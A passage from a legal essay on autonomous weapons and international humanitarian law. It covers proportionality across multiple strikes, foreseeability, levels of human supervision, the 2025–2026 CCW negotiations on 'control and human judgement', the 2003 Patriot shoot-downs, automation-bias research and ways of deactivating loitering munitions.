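| Trigger | Three | When each vehicle triggers a strike | The same three comparisons, with the facts at that time | Third is excessive, unless the street has emptied |

If the whole operation counts as one attack, the officer can argue that seven expected civilian deaths are not excessive for stopping an armoured advance. Yet six of those deaths would come from the strike on the carrier, which does almost nothing to stop the advance. Assessing the three strikes together can therefore allow one that would be excessive on its own. It can also rule out an acceptable strike, because if the total were excessive, the officer would have to give up attacking the tank in open country, which endangers no civilians.

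Under the ICRC's reading, the problem becomes apparent before launch, because the officer may not activate the drone while it could strike the carrier outside the bakery. The officer must either keep the drone away from that street or use something else.

On the trigger reading the comparison is the same, but the facts may be more favourable to the attacker. If the bakery closed at four and the drone reaches the carrier at five, the strike may be lawful after all. But someone has to know that the bakery has closed. If nobody is watching, the only human judgement available is the one the officer made at noon, and the trigger reading gives much the same result as the ICRC's.

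Supporters of the whole-operation reading can partly defend it by pointing to Article 57, which requires all feasible precautions to minimise expected harm even when that harm is not excessive. An officer who could easily exclude the bakery's street would have to do so, whether the operation counted as one attack or several. But excluding the street would not be feasible if the drone's software accepted only a large rectangular search area and the officer had no other way to stop the tanks. In that case, only a separate proportionality assessment would show that the third strike is excessive.

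### Military advantage from the attack "as a whole"

States were arguing about pooling long before the debate over autonomous weapons. Ten of them, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack considered "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts", and the ICRC cites the US military's law of war manual for the same position. The position is sensible because destroying one radar may bring little advantage by itself, but a great deal if it opens a gap for the aircraft that follow. An assessment that ignored those aircraft would leave out the purpose of the strike.

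A commander can stretch "the whole" too far, until it covers almost anything. The ICRC, citing a study group of the International Law Association, insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. Whether several strikes belong to the same attack depends on how they are related, for instance whether they are all meant to destroy a single composite objective. The ICRC's example is a set of loitering weapons sent against radars as part of a complex attack on an enemy's air-defence system. The attacker may then assess each strike's advantage in light of the attack on the system. If the strikes are not related in this way, the attacker must assess each one's advantage separately.

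The states' formula concerns military advantage and leaves open how to treat civilian harm. If the officer in the valley compared the harm from each strike with the advantage of the entire operation, the same advantage would count three times. The six deaths at the bakery and the death at the farm would both look acceptable because the drone also destroyed two tanks. A more consistent approach credits each strike only with what it contributes to the whole, as the ICRC does with the radars. Destroying the broken-down carrier still contributes very little, so the third strike remains excessive. The result might change if the third vehicle were the command post directing the advance.

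This still leaves room for abuse, because the commander defines the aim. An aim such as "weakening enemy armour in the valley" would make strikes on any three armoured vehicles there count as one attack. Kwik's test of closeness in time and space does not depend on a stated aim, but it could treat strikes on radars far apart as separate attacks even when they serve a single raid. Combining the two tests would probably work better than using either alone.

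### Judging every possible strike in advance

Because the ICRC treats every attack as beginning at activation, the user must be sure at that moment that any strike the weapon may carry out would be lawful. The officer in the valley must therefore work out what else could match the target profile, such as a large bulldozer, and who is likely to be near each possible target at different hours. The officer must also consider indirect harm, such as the death of hospital patients after a strike cuts the power. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on such effects, provided they are reasonably foreseeable. The value of a target can also change, so a tank may be worth much less at five o'clock than at noon if the enemy has abandoned the advance.

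A commander cannot list every possible strike, but may only need to check the worst one. If it would be lawful to strike the least valuable vehicle in the most crowded place at the busiest hour, the other strikes should be lawful too. The captain of a warship far from shore can check this quickly because few civilians are nearby. In the valley, the worst case is the carrier outside the bakery, and striking it would be unlawful. In a city, soldiers and civilians are so close together that at least one possible strike will nearly always be unlawful, which is why the ICRC insists on strict limits.

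The choice between pooling strikes and assessing them separately matters even more when a strike is unlikely. Suppose the drone has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the carrier. An officer who pools the strikes can discount the six deaths to 0.6, which reduces the expected total from seven to 1.6. An officer who assesses the third strike separately gains nothing from the discount, because the military advantage of destroying the carrier is also ten times less likely, and the strike remains as disproportionate as before. This is a good reason to assess even unlikely strikes one by one.

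The demand cannot cover everything physically possible, though. A sensor may fail in a way no test revealed, and refugees may appear on almost any road. Taken literally, the ICRC's phrase "any and all possible strikes" would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon. The ICRC qualifies this phrase by requiring users to account only for "reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes", and its proposed ban on unpredictable use would require only that a user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack is not indiscriminate.

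Users still have responsibilities after judging an attack in advance. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, partly because they may have a duty to cancel it.

### What counts as foreseeable

SIPRI found that states seem to agree that IHL does not require certainty about a weapon's effects, but that nobody has settled how much uncertainty it allows. Some states and experts say users must be "reasonably certain" of the effects or have "sufficient assurance" about them. The United States refers to a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol sets a stricter standard for identifying targets, under which a commander with even slight doubt should seek more information.

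These standards can lead to different answers about the same launch. If the officer knows nothing about daily life in the valley, a good-faith assessment of the available information might still allow the launch. The stricter standard would require the officer to find out more first. It is better here because it fits the duty to verify targets and because ignorance would otherwise make an attack easier to justify.

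Some changes are foreseeable to anyone who asks, such as market days and the end of the school day. A competent officer should also foresee how the enemy will react. Once the first tank is burning, the other crews may well drive in among the houses for cover. The officer could not have foreseen an unannounced wedding, but could have foreseen that people in an inhabited valley might gather somewhere within six hours. Whether an event counts as foreseeable therefore depends largely on how generally one describes it, and IHL has no rule on how general the description should be.

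Arguments about foreseeability often concern knock-on effects when the weapon is an ordinary one, but SIPRI points out that with autonomous weapons they also concern the immediate effect, which is what the weapon hits. Participants in SIPRI's workshop therefore thought a user should know what kinds of people or objects the weapon might strike, what influences whether and when it strikes, and how its surroundings affect it. They thought the user should also know how and when to interact with it, how likely it is to malfunction or misidentify a target, and any other facts that bear on the attack's lawfulness. Several thought it unrealistic to require deep technical knowledge of the programming.

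Foreseeability also matters after something has gone wrong. States and experts appear to agree that an unintended strike does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the error that caused it and the attacker had taken enough care to comply with the rules. How much care is enough remains unclear. If an officer calls a strike on a school bus an accident, for example, an investigator may argue that it was foreseeable because the bus passes every afternoon.

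SIPRI recommended in 2023 that states work through concrete scenarios together. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, scheduled four such workshops for delegates during the expert group's final session in 2026, according to UNODA. A useful exercise would be to give officers from several armed forces the same valley, weapon and intelligence, and see whether they agree on whether to launch.

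## How much human supervision the law requires

Suppose an officer assesses all the possible strikes in a valley at noon, then leaves a drone to search there until six. Lawyers disagree about whether someone must watch the drone during those hours. Those who believe so derive the duty mainly from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, while others hold that a careful decision before launch can be enough.

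### Four levels of supervision

In the closest form of human involvement, an operator approves each strike separately. The weapon finds a target, such as a vehicle, shows it to the operator and waits for approval. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". A weapon in this mode is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition, but it may still count as autonomous under paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements if it can also fire without approval.

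Under supervision with a veto, the weapon strikes unless the operator stops it. The main difference from requiring separate approval is that the weapon still strikes if the operator does nothing, for example because they are distracted.

An operator may also be able to watch a munition without being able to stop it. The munition might send back pictures but receive no new commands, perhaps because of enemy jamming. Supervision cannot then prevent the strike in progress, but an operator who sees that the munition has hit the wrong target can still call for medics and hold back the next launch.

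Finally, people may exercise control only before activation, as they do with a mine or a Harpy, and nobody monitors the weapon afterwards.

These levels describe how a force uses a weapon more than the weapon itself. The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. An operator can also lose the ability to veto an attack without anyone changing a setting. If a gun detects and hits its target in three seconds and the operator needs five to understand the display, the operator cannot intervene in time. Someone who can veto attacks by one drone may be unable to do so in practice when supervising forty.

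### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Campaigners wanted a phrase that would exclude nominal control, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and in 2013 the British group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still calls the need for it urgent, but the phrase has never had an agreed definition. Many of its supporters would accept a ship's gun that fires at missiles and reject a drone that hunts people for hours, but the word "meaningful" does not define the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

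The CCW's expert group preferred the term "context-appropriate", and its November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether "context-appropriate" allows indirect control in some situations, for instance before the weapon starts selecting. The second reading fits the term better, since "context-appropriate" makes the required level of supervision depend on the situation.

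The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 no longer contained the prohibition. It instead described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and listed measures through which states "should" ensure it. None of these measures requires anyone to watch the weapon while it operates. They include a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, limits on the scale of the operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon or have it neutralise itself.

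According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair also moved the formula from the part of the draft that restates existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The draft is therefore poor evidence that present law contains a general requirement of human control.

The United States would not accept the term "human control". In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, summarises a useful distinction Pakistan drew between judgement and control in 2025. Judgement means answering the legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Control means being able to act on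 the answers by starting, stopping or changing the attack. An officer who correctly concludes that a strike would be unlawful but cannot prevent it has exercised judgement without control.

At the final session, delegations argued over the chair's suggestion to change "human judgement and control", the wording of the July 2026 draft, to "control and human judgement". "Human" covers both nouns in the older wording but may cover only judgement in the newer one. Pakistan warned that the change invited the reading that "a machine could control itself", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. The United Kingdom also supported it, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the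 controls that armed forces apply. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking "human" to both words.

A more important dispute was over a condition in the chair's proposal, which said people would exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine", on the basis of the attack's anticipated effects, that the use would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this determination could become a substitute for control. A state could meet the condition by deciding in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully, even if it had little ability to constrain what the weapon did next. Norway also disliked the implication that a decision before activation is always enough. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon is operating, including when changed circumstances require a new assessment.

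Singapore thought that similar wording from Ireland implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it meant only that, if the law requires a judgement at a certain time, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that time. This answers Singapore's objection in principle but leaves open the main point in dispute, which is when the law requires a new judgement. Israel objected that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and wanted the paragraph to cover only whether the use complies with the law.

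On 3 September the chair deleted an earlier paragraph, which changed the number of the paragraph on control and human judgement from 36 to 35. According to the United Nations transcript, he grouped it with the neighbouring paragraphs and took them to an informal meeting that evening. The word order he had suggested remained. When he presented the adopted elements a week later, the United Nations recorded him describing a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", and a specification of how people exercise that control and judgement.

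Human Rights Watch says the final scope is limited to IHL and regrets that the reference to ethical considerations was removed. The chair's phrase may be slightly broader. Norway argued during the debate that a similar American formula would also cover human rights law, to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. According to 한겨레21, the final report also lacks the June draft's clause against a weapon changing its own mission parameters without human approval. Türkiye was still interpreting paragraph 36(d), on mission parameters, a few hours before adoption, so any deletion must have come very late.

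At the same meeting, Türkiye said it understands the formula's references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard beyond existing IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that they should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use.

This is one state's statement, but few delegations would dispute its main point that constant direct control is unnecessary. Norway and Pakistan had both accepted this, though they wanted stronger wording. The ICRC's delegate had agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Türkiye's wording is also narrow enough to be consistent with a duty to supervise some phases of an operation, or to check on the weapon from time to time.

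| Formula | Main users | Is control only before activation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners, since 2013 | Disputed among supporters |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | December 2025 draft | Sometimes, depending on the situation |
| Control and human judgement | The 2026 elements | Sometimes, on Türkiye's reading |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States | Sometimes, if senior officials approve the weapon |

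### The argument for a duty to supervise

The legal case for supervision does not depend on any of these formulas. It starts from rules that already bind states:

1. IHL places its duties on human beings.
2. Those duties require judgements that depend on the circumstances.
3. The circumstances change after activation.
4. Therefore someone must watch the weapon after activation.

Almost nobody disputes that the legal duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they act for, but states disagree about what this implies. At the final session, Israel argued that the law prescribes an outcome and leaves the decision-making process to each state. On that view, a weapon that hits only lawful targets complies with the law, whether or not anyone deliberated about each target.

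International humanitarian law regulates how people decide to attack as well as the results, although they can decide well before the strike. Part of the law of distinction can be understood in terms of results alone, but proportionality is hard to understand that way because it depends on expected harm, which somebody has to assess beforehand. An attacker who launches without considering civilians has failed to take precautions, even if by luck none are harmed.

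It is also hard to deny that the judgements depend on circumstances. The United Kingdom's delegate cited Article 57 to make this point, since it calls for judgements about an attack's expected effects and anticipated military advantage.

How much circumstances change after activation depends on where the weapon is used and for how long. They change little around a warship far from shore during the ten seconds in which a missile approaches, but a great deal in an inhabited valley over an afternoon.

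Even where they do change, the conclusion does not strictly follow. A commander may be able to foresee the changes and allow for them. If a road carries civilian traffic after three o'clock, a weapon that shuts itself down at two does not need a person to watch for that traffic. A commander can also choose a place where no change is likely to make a strike unlawful, such as a fenced compound or an empty stretch of sea. The argument therefore needs the further premise that some relevant change could occur that the user has neither foreseen nor excluded. Even with that premise, it follows only that the user must either arrange supervision or refrain from launching.

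A simple calculation shows how limits on use can substitute for a supervisor. Suppose the drone's software mistakes every bus for a troop carrier, and buses cross its search area at random, on average once in ten hours. The chance that at least one bus crosses during a flight of *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*T*/10), which is about 45% for a six-hour flight and 2.5% for a fifteen-minute flight. If a supervisor catches nine out of ten mistakes on the six-hour flight, the chance of hitting at least one bus falls to about 6%, still more than twice the risk of the unsupervised fifteen-minute flight.

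The figures are invented, and an army that knew about such a fault should not launch the drone. But they show that requiring a supervisor for every autonomous weapon could fail to serve its purpose, because a commander could comply and still create more danger than one who relied on a tight time limit.

The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) gives some support to the view that the law requires supervision after launch. Norway reads it as requiring reassessment when circumstances change, and the word "constant" suggests that the duty continues after launch. But the article does not mention monitoring, and commanders can take care without watching a weapon continuously. The more cautious reading is that they must act on information that reaches them and must not plan an operation so that no information can. If a patrol radios that a convoy of refugees has entered the valley, the officer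 should be able to respond, whether or not anyone was watching the drone's camera. This raises the question of whether commanders must be able to switch a weapon off, which is separate from whether they must watch it.

Article 57 more directly supports a duty to supervise because it requires feasible precautions. If a drone already sends back video and a trained operator is free to watch it, watching is feasible, and a commander who leaves the video unwatched would need a good reason. The duty does not arise where jamming makes a link impossible or the engagement lasts two seconds.

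One objection is that this reading rewards armies for buying weapons without a video link, since operators cannot be blamed for failing to watch a feed they do not have. Article 57 partly addresses this because it also covers the choice of weapon. An attacker who has both kinds and could use either must take feasible precautions in choosing between them. But this argument mostly does not apply to an army that bought only the cheaper weapons, without the link, years ago. General duties to review new weapons and to use only lawful ones would still apply, but they do not clearly require a state to pay for the link.

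### Where limits cannot replace supervision

Tight limits on where and when a weapon operates cannot replace human supervision when a target may become unlawful to attack at any moment. A tank crew may climb out and surrender within seconds of the first explosion, and the strike itself often makes soldiers surrender or leaves them too badly wounded to fight. Shortening a weapon's flight to fifteen minutes reduces the number of strikes, but it does not make a particular crew's surrender any more foreseeable. Having someone who can see what is happening is therefore valuable even under tight limits when a weapon strikes people, or vehicles with people in them. The problem arises less often with anti-radar weapons and guns that shoot down missiles, although radars also have crews.

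An enemy who learns the limits can also exploit them. If the officer excludes the villages, enemy vehicles will drive towards them, and civilians may well flee from there into the open ground where the drone is searching. An opponent can also place decoys that match the target profile near civilian buildings. A user can anticipate some of this, but the more the enemy adapts, the less reliable a forecast made at noon will be by five o'clock.

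The weapon itself may also change. A damaged sensor or a navigation fault can invalidate the user's assumptions even if conditions on the ground stay as predicted. Area limits help only if the part that enforces them still works. A supervisor watching the drone's position on a map could notice that it had left the search area, unless the display relied on the same faulty navigation.

Limits on use work best for the weapons that need them least, such as a ship's gun, which already has a short range. A commander gives a loitering munition a large area and several hours to search because nobody knows where the enemy is. Limits tight enough to make every strike foreseeable would remove much of its military value, and an ordinary guided weapon might then do as well. For searches over inhabited land, the realistic choice is therefore often between supervising the weapon and not using it.

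The ICRC's delegate described a layered response in which states would rule out the systems that are hardest to control and apply all the draft's measures to the rest, with details that vary from case to case. Canada and Israel thought states could choose among the measures according to circumstances. The ICRC has the better argument where one measure covers what another cannot, as with surrender. Canada's flexibility seems harmless for the gun on a warship.

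### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A supervisor is useful only if they notice mistakes and correct them in time. The best-known evidence comes from the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming towards the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's crew had had about a minute to decide. It concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the battery crew's training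 had not focused on spotting false alarms.

This was a case of separate approval, the closest level of supervision. The approval step did not help because the people approving the launch had almost no information beyond what the system gave them. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they also had a poorer picture of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

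On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft American policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew brought their launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. By his account, the crew could in principle have vetoed the launch but did not understand that they needed to do so then.

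The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in its *Report on Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Engineers had designed the system to defend against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that with so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone eventually. It recommended more operator involvement, and changes to software, displays and training to allow it.

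The Patriot cases are evidence about human performance, but they offer little evidence about breaches of IHL because the victims were military aircrew on the same side. They also do not show that removing the operators would have helped, because the software misclassified the aircraft.

People can also make mistakes when a machine gives them correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were under great stress and expected an attack. More human involvement would not obviously have prevented this, although a calmer crew with a better display might have.

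### Automation bias, attention and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests and to neglect evidence against it. It can lead people to approve a wrong suggestion, or to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied how people use unreliable automated advice in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants matched weapons to targets on a simulated battlefield, with several kinds of automated help and at two levels of reliability. Correct advice made them faster. When the software that recommended decisions gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more if the software was usually right than if it failed often. Making a weapon more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain. The total number of errors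 may still fall, but a force should not assume that operators will stay as good at spotting them. The sample was small, though the pattern fits what the Defense Science Board found about Patriot crews.

Holbrook and colleagues studied decisions to kill more directly in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across two experiments, 558 people briefly saw images of simulated targets, decided whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The participants were not soldiers facing real consequences, and the images were hard to remember, which made deferring to the robot more tempting. But their first judgements were better than chance, while the robot disagreed at random. Participants still reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

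Familiarity with AI affects how much people trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting. The sample represented the general public, so the result may not apply to professional crews, who train on one system for months.

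People struggle to stay attentive even without advice from a machine. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had participants watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. Their detection rate fell noticeably after the first half-hour. Supervising a reliable weapon is a similar task, since almost nothing happens for long periods and the one event that matters may last only seconds. Shorter shifts help but require more operators.

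The number of weapons per operator matters for the same reason. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each participant handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing other tasks. Their performance and their awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The researchers suggested that performance starts to decline seriously once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

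The limit of sixteen applies only to missiles like these, which needed just occasional decisions. Checking whether each target is lawful would take longer. An operator who watches twenty video feeds for fifteen seconds each sees any given feed once every five minutes. In that time, a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres. Software can direct the operator to the feed that seems to need attention, but the operator then relies on software to detect software errors.

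If a commander counts supervision as a precaution, it should count only for what it can achieve. A supervisor with a minute to decide and an independent source of information reduces the risk to civilians, but one who has three seconds to decide, thirty weapons to watch and only the weapon's own classification to go on reduces it very little. In the second case, the commander has to judge the launch almost as if nobody were supervising it.

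Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". At the final session, Ukraine wanted "must" instead, arguing that mitigating bias is part of the precautions that parties to a conflict already have to take. This argument is persuasive because a precaution that predictably fails is hardly a precaution, but the stronger wording would not establish how many drones a state should assign to each operator.

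### The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, so the right level may differ between weapons, types of warfare and situations. All four levels of supervision can meet the standard.

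The directive adds procedures to this loose standard. It requires realistic testing, training, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements address some of what went wrong with the Patriot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. As internal policy, the directive binds American forces but creates no obligation towards other states, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

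Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets. The limits on how these systems are used justify the exemption better than the operator's supervision does. The systems strike incoming missiles and similar objects close to what they defend, which protects civilians more than a supervisor who has the least time and the most to watch during such attacks.

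The difference between judgement and control may already affect a commercial contract. According to Varella, OpenAI's reported agreement with the US military in early 2026 bars the use of its AI system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The directive requires human judgement, and a few weeks after the agreement, American delegates refused to accept "human control" as a legal standard. If the reported wording is accurate, the restriction may apply to very few weapons unless a court or the department treats the two terms as equivalent.

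## Deactivation and the duty to call off an attack

Suppose the patrol's warning about refugees in the valley reaches the officer at three o'clock, and the expected harm to civilians is now excessive. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I then requires the attack to be cancelled or suspended, as it would if the target turned out to have special protection, like a hospital. The officer agrees that the attack has to stop, but the drone has no radio receiver, so it will go on searching until six.

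### Whether a duty to cancel requires a means of cancelling

The duty to call off an attack would mean little if an army could escape it by buying weapons that nobody can stop. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons need to be designed so that a person can monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time to cancel or suspend an attack when the law requires it. It also treats the duty to cancel as evidence that instructions issued before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves.

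The obvious objection is that armies have always used weapons they cannot recall once released, such as howitzer shells, unguided bombs and most ballistic missiles, and no state reads Article 57 as outlawing them. The article's wording also supports this objection, since the duty to cancel or suspend an attack arises only when something "becomes apparent". The customary version of the rule requires only that a party do everything feasible to cancel or suspend.

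Defenders of the duty reply that a person chooses a shell's target and that the shell usually hits it within a minute or two, so little can change on the way. Some weapons meet only one of these conditions. A cruise missile takes much longer, but it flies towards a bunker that somebody picked and that is unlikely to become a civilian object on the way. A ship's automatic gun fires at targets nobody picked, but within seconds and at close range. A Harpy circling for hours meets neither condition, because its user chose no particular radar and much can change before it finds one.

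NATO's 1999 bombing of a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia shows how lawyers have treated the last seconds of an attack. An aircraft fired a guided weapon at the bridge, and a passenger train came onto it just before impact. The crew then fired a second weapon at the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. A committee reviewing the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal reported in 2000 that the person controlling the first weapon had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The committee recommended against investigating either strike, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in firing the second weapon.

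Few people would blame a crew for not stopping a strike that could not be stopped, but the second shot required a new decision, and by then the crew could have known about the train. An autonomous weapon that can strike repeatedly might strike a second time without anyone making a new decision. Being able to stop it after the first mistake is therefore valuable even if nobody could have prevented that mistake.

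Article 57 probably does not oblige states to fit every weapon with an off switch, so the ICRC's statement about design goes further than the text on this point. But the lack of a switch is a reason not to launch a weapon. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require attackers to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid deactivation over one that doesn't, or to use a non-autonomous weapon.

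On this view, the officer did not break the law at three o'clock merely by failing to reach a drone that had no receiver. Any violation happened at noon, for example if a drone with a receiver was available and would have done the job. At three, the officer must still do whatever is feasible, which might mean asking the patrol to turn the convoy back or having someone shoot the drone down.

### How long the duty lasts

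If an attack begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, the officer may have to cancel it at any time between noon and six. If it begins only when a target triggers a strike, the duty could apply only during the few seconds of the drone's final dive, when hardly anyone could comply. Even on this second view, though, an officer who learns about the convoy at three could have a duty to cancel strikes that would otherwise follow at four, because people can cancel an attack before it starts.

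How lawyers count attacks also affects what the officer must stop. If each strike is a separate attack, the officer has to prevent the strike on the carrier outside the bakery but may let the drone go on striking tanks. This works only if the drone can accept a new no-strike zone in flight. If it has only an off switch, the officer would have to give up the lawful strikes as well, and might hesitate to use the switch. If the whole operation is one attack, the expected harm at the bakery might not trigger the duty, because the officer could weigh it against the value of all three vehicles.

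### Ways of stopping a weapon

Engineers can build in several automatic mechanisms besides a human abort command. The CCW's Amended Protocol II on mines (1996) defines three of them. Self-destruction destroys the munition. Self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, for instance by locking the fuse. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable by irreversibly exhausting a part it needs, such as a battery. Drones can also return to base.

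| Mechanism | How it can fail | What is left if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Human abort | The command arrives too late, or jamming blocks it | A working weapon that may resume its search |
| Timed self-destruction | The timer fails, or the explosion injures people nearby | Fragments |
| Self-neutralisation | The mechanism sticks, and nobody can tell from outside | An inert weapon that still contains explosive |
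| Self-deactivation | The battery lasts longer than expected | An inert weapon that still contains explosive |
| Return to base | The drone lacks fuel or loses its navigation signal | A weapon that its owner can use again |

Only a human abort lets someone respond to an unforeseen event. A timer that deactivates the weapon at six o'clock does not protect refugees who arrive at three. An automatic mechanism is more useful for preventing a weapon from staying active after its user has lost track of it. Returning to base counts as deactivation only if the drone stops attacking targets on the way.

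Self-destruction and self-deactivation work well as a pair. If a mine's battery dies before its electronic self-destruct mechanism fires, the loss of power can also disable the fuse. Two mechanisms that relied on the same clock would give much less protection.

An abort link also gives the enemy something to attack. Someone who can imitate the command can switch the weapon off, or perhaps take control of it. The American directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by Scharre (2023), calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the consequences of such interference. The ICRC cautions that features such as self-deactivation do not in themselves fulfil the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

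### A seven-second response and a four-second dive

In a hypothetical attack, a loitering munition over a country road selects a lorry that matches its target profile and immediately begins its 4-second final dive. The supervisor's screen takes 2 seconds to detect and display the selection. The supervisor then needs 3 seconds to recognise that the lorry is civilian and 1 second to send the abort command, and the munition needs 1 second to pull out. The whole response takes 7 seconds, so the munition hits the lorry 3 seconds before it could have turned away, while the supervisor is still looking at the picture.

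Better electronics would not solve this, because the response would take 5 seconds even if the screen showed the selection instantly. The munition has to wait before it dives. A wait of 3 seconds would only just be enough for a perfectly alert supervisor. A wait of 10 seconds would delay impact until 14 seconds after selection, which leaves 7 seconds to spare.

The wait gives the supervisor time to correct a wrong selection. However long it lasts, nobody can call off the munition in the last 7 seconds before impact, so the wait does not help a cyclist who comes round the bend with 6 seconds left. Only the choice of place, time and warhead can protect people who arrive that late.

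Waiting also has a military disadvantage. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds and may reach a wood or a village. A gun that shoots down missiles could not do its job if it waited that long. But where the disadvantage is small, the duty to take feasible precautions probably requires waiting. The ICRC's position supports this, since it holds that a weapon's speed cannot excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon.

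### When the enemy jams the link

Jamming, which drowns out a drone's radio signal with noise, is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. A weapon that needs no instructions can keep going without a signal, but jamming also blocks the command to abort its attack.

The war in Ukraine shows how strong the incentive for autonomous navigation is. Watling and Reynolds reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that between 60 and 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, for several reasons including jamming. Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate is rough, but an army would find even half that improvement hard to refuse.

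On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal switched to following a planned route using artificial intelligence, and their warheads went off at the designated target. People had chosen the targets beforehand, so these drones would probably not be autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. But nobody could have recalled them once the link was gone, which matters less at an air base full of bombers than it would in a town.

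The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If that is correct, the V2U is an autonomous weapon and could keep finding new targets after losing its link. But this account comes from Russia's enemy and includes little about how well the drone performs.

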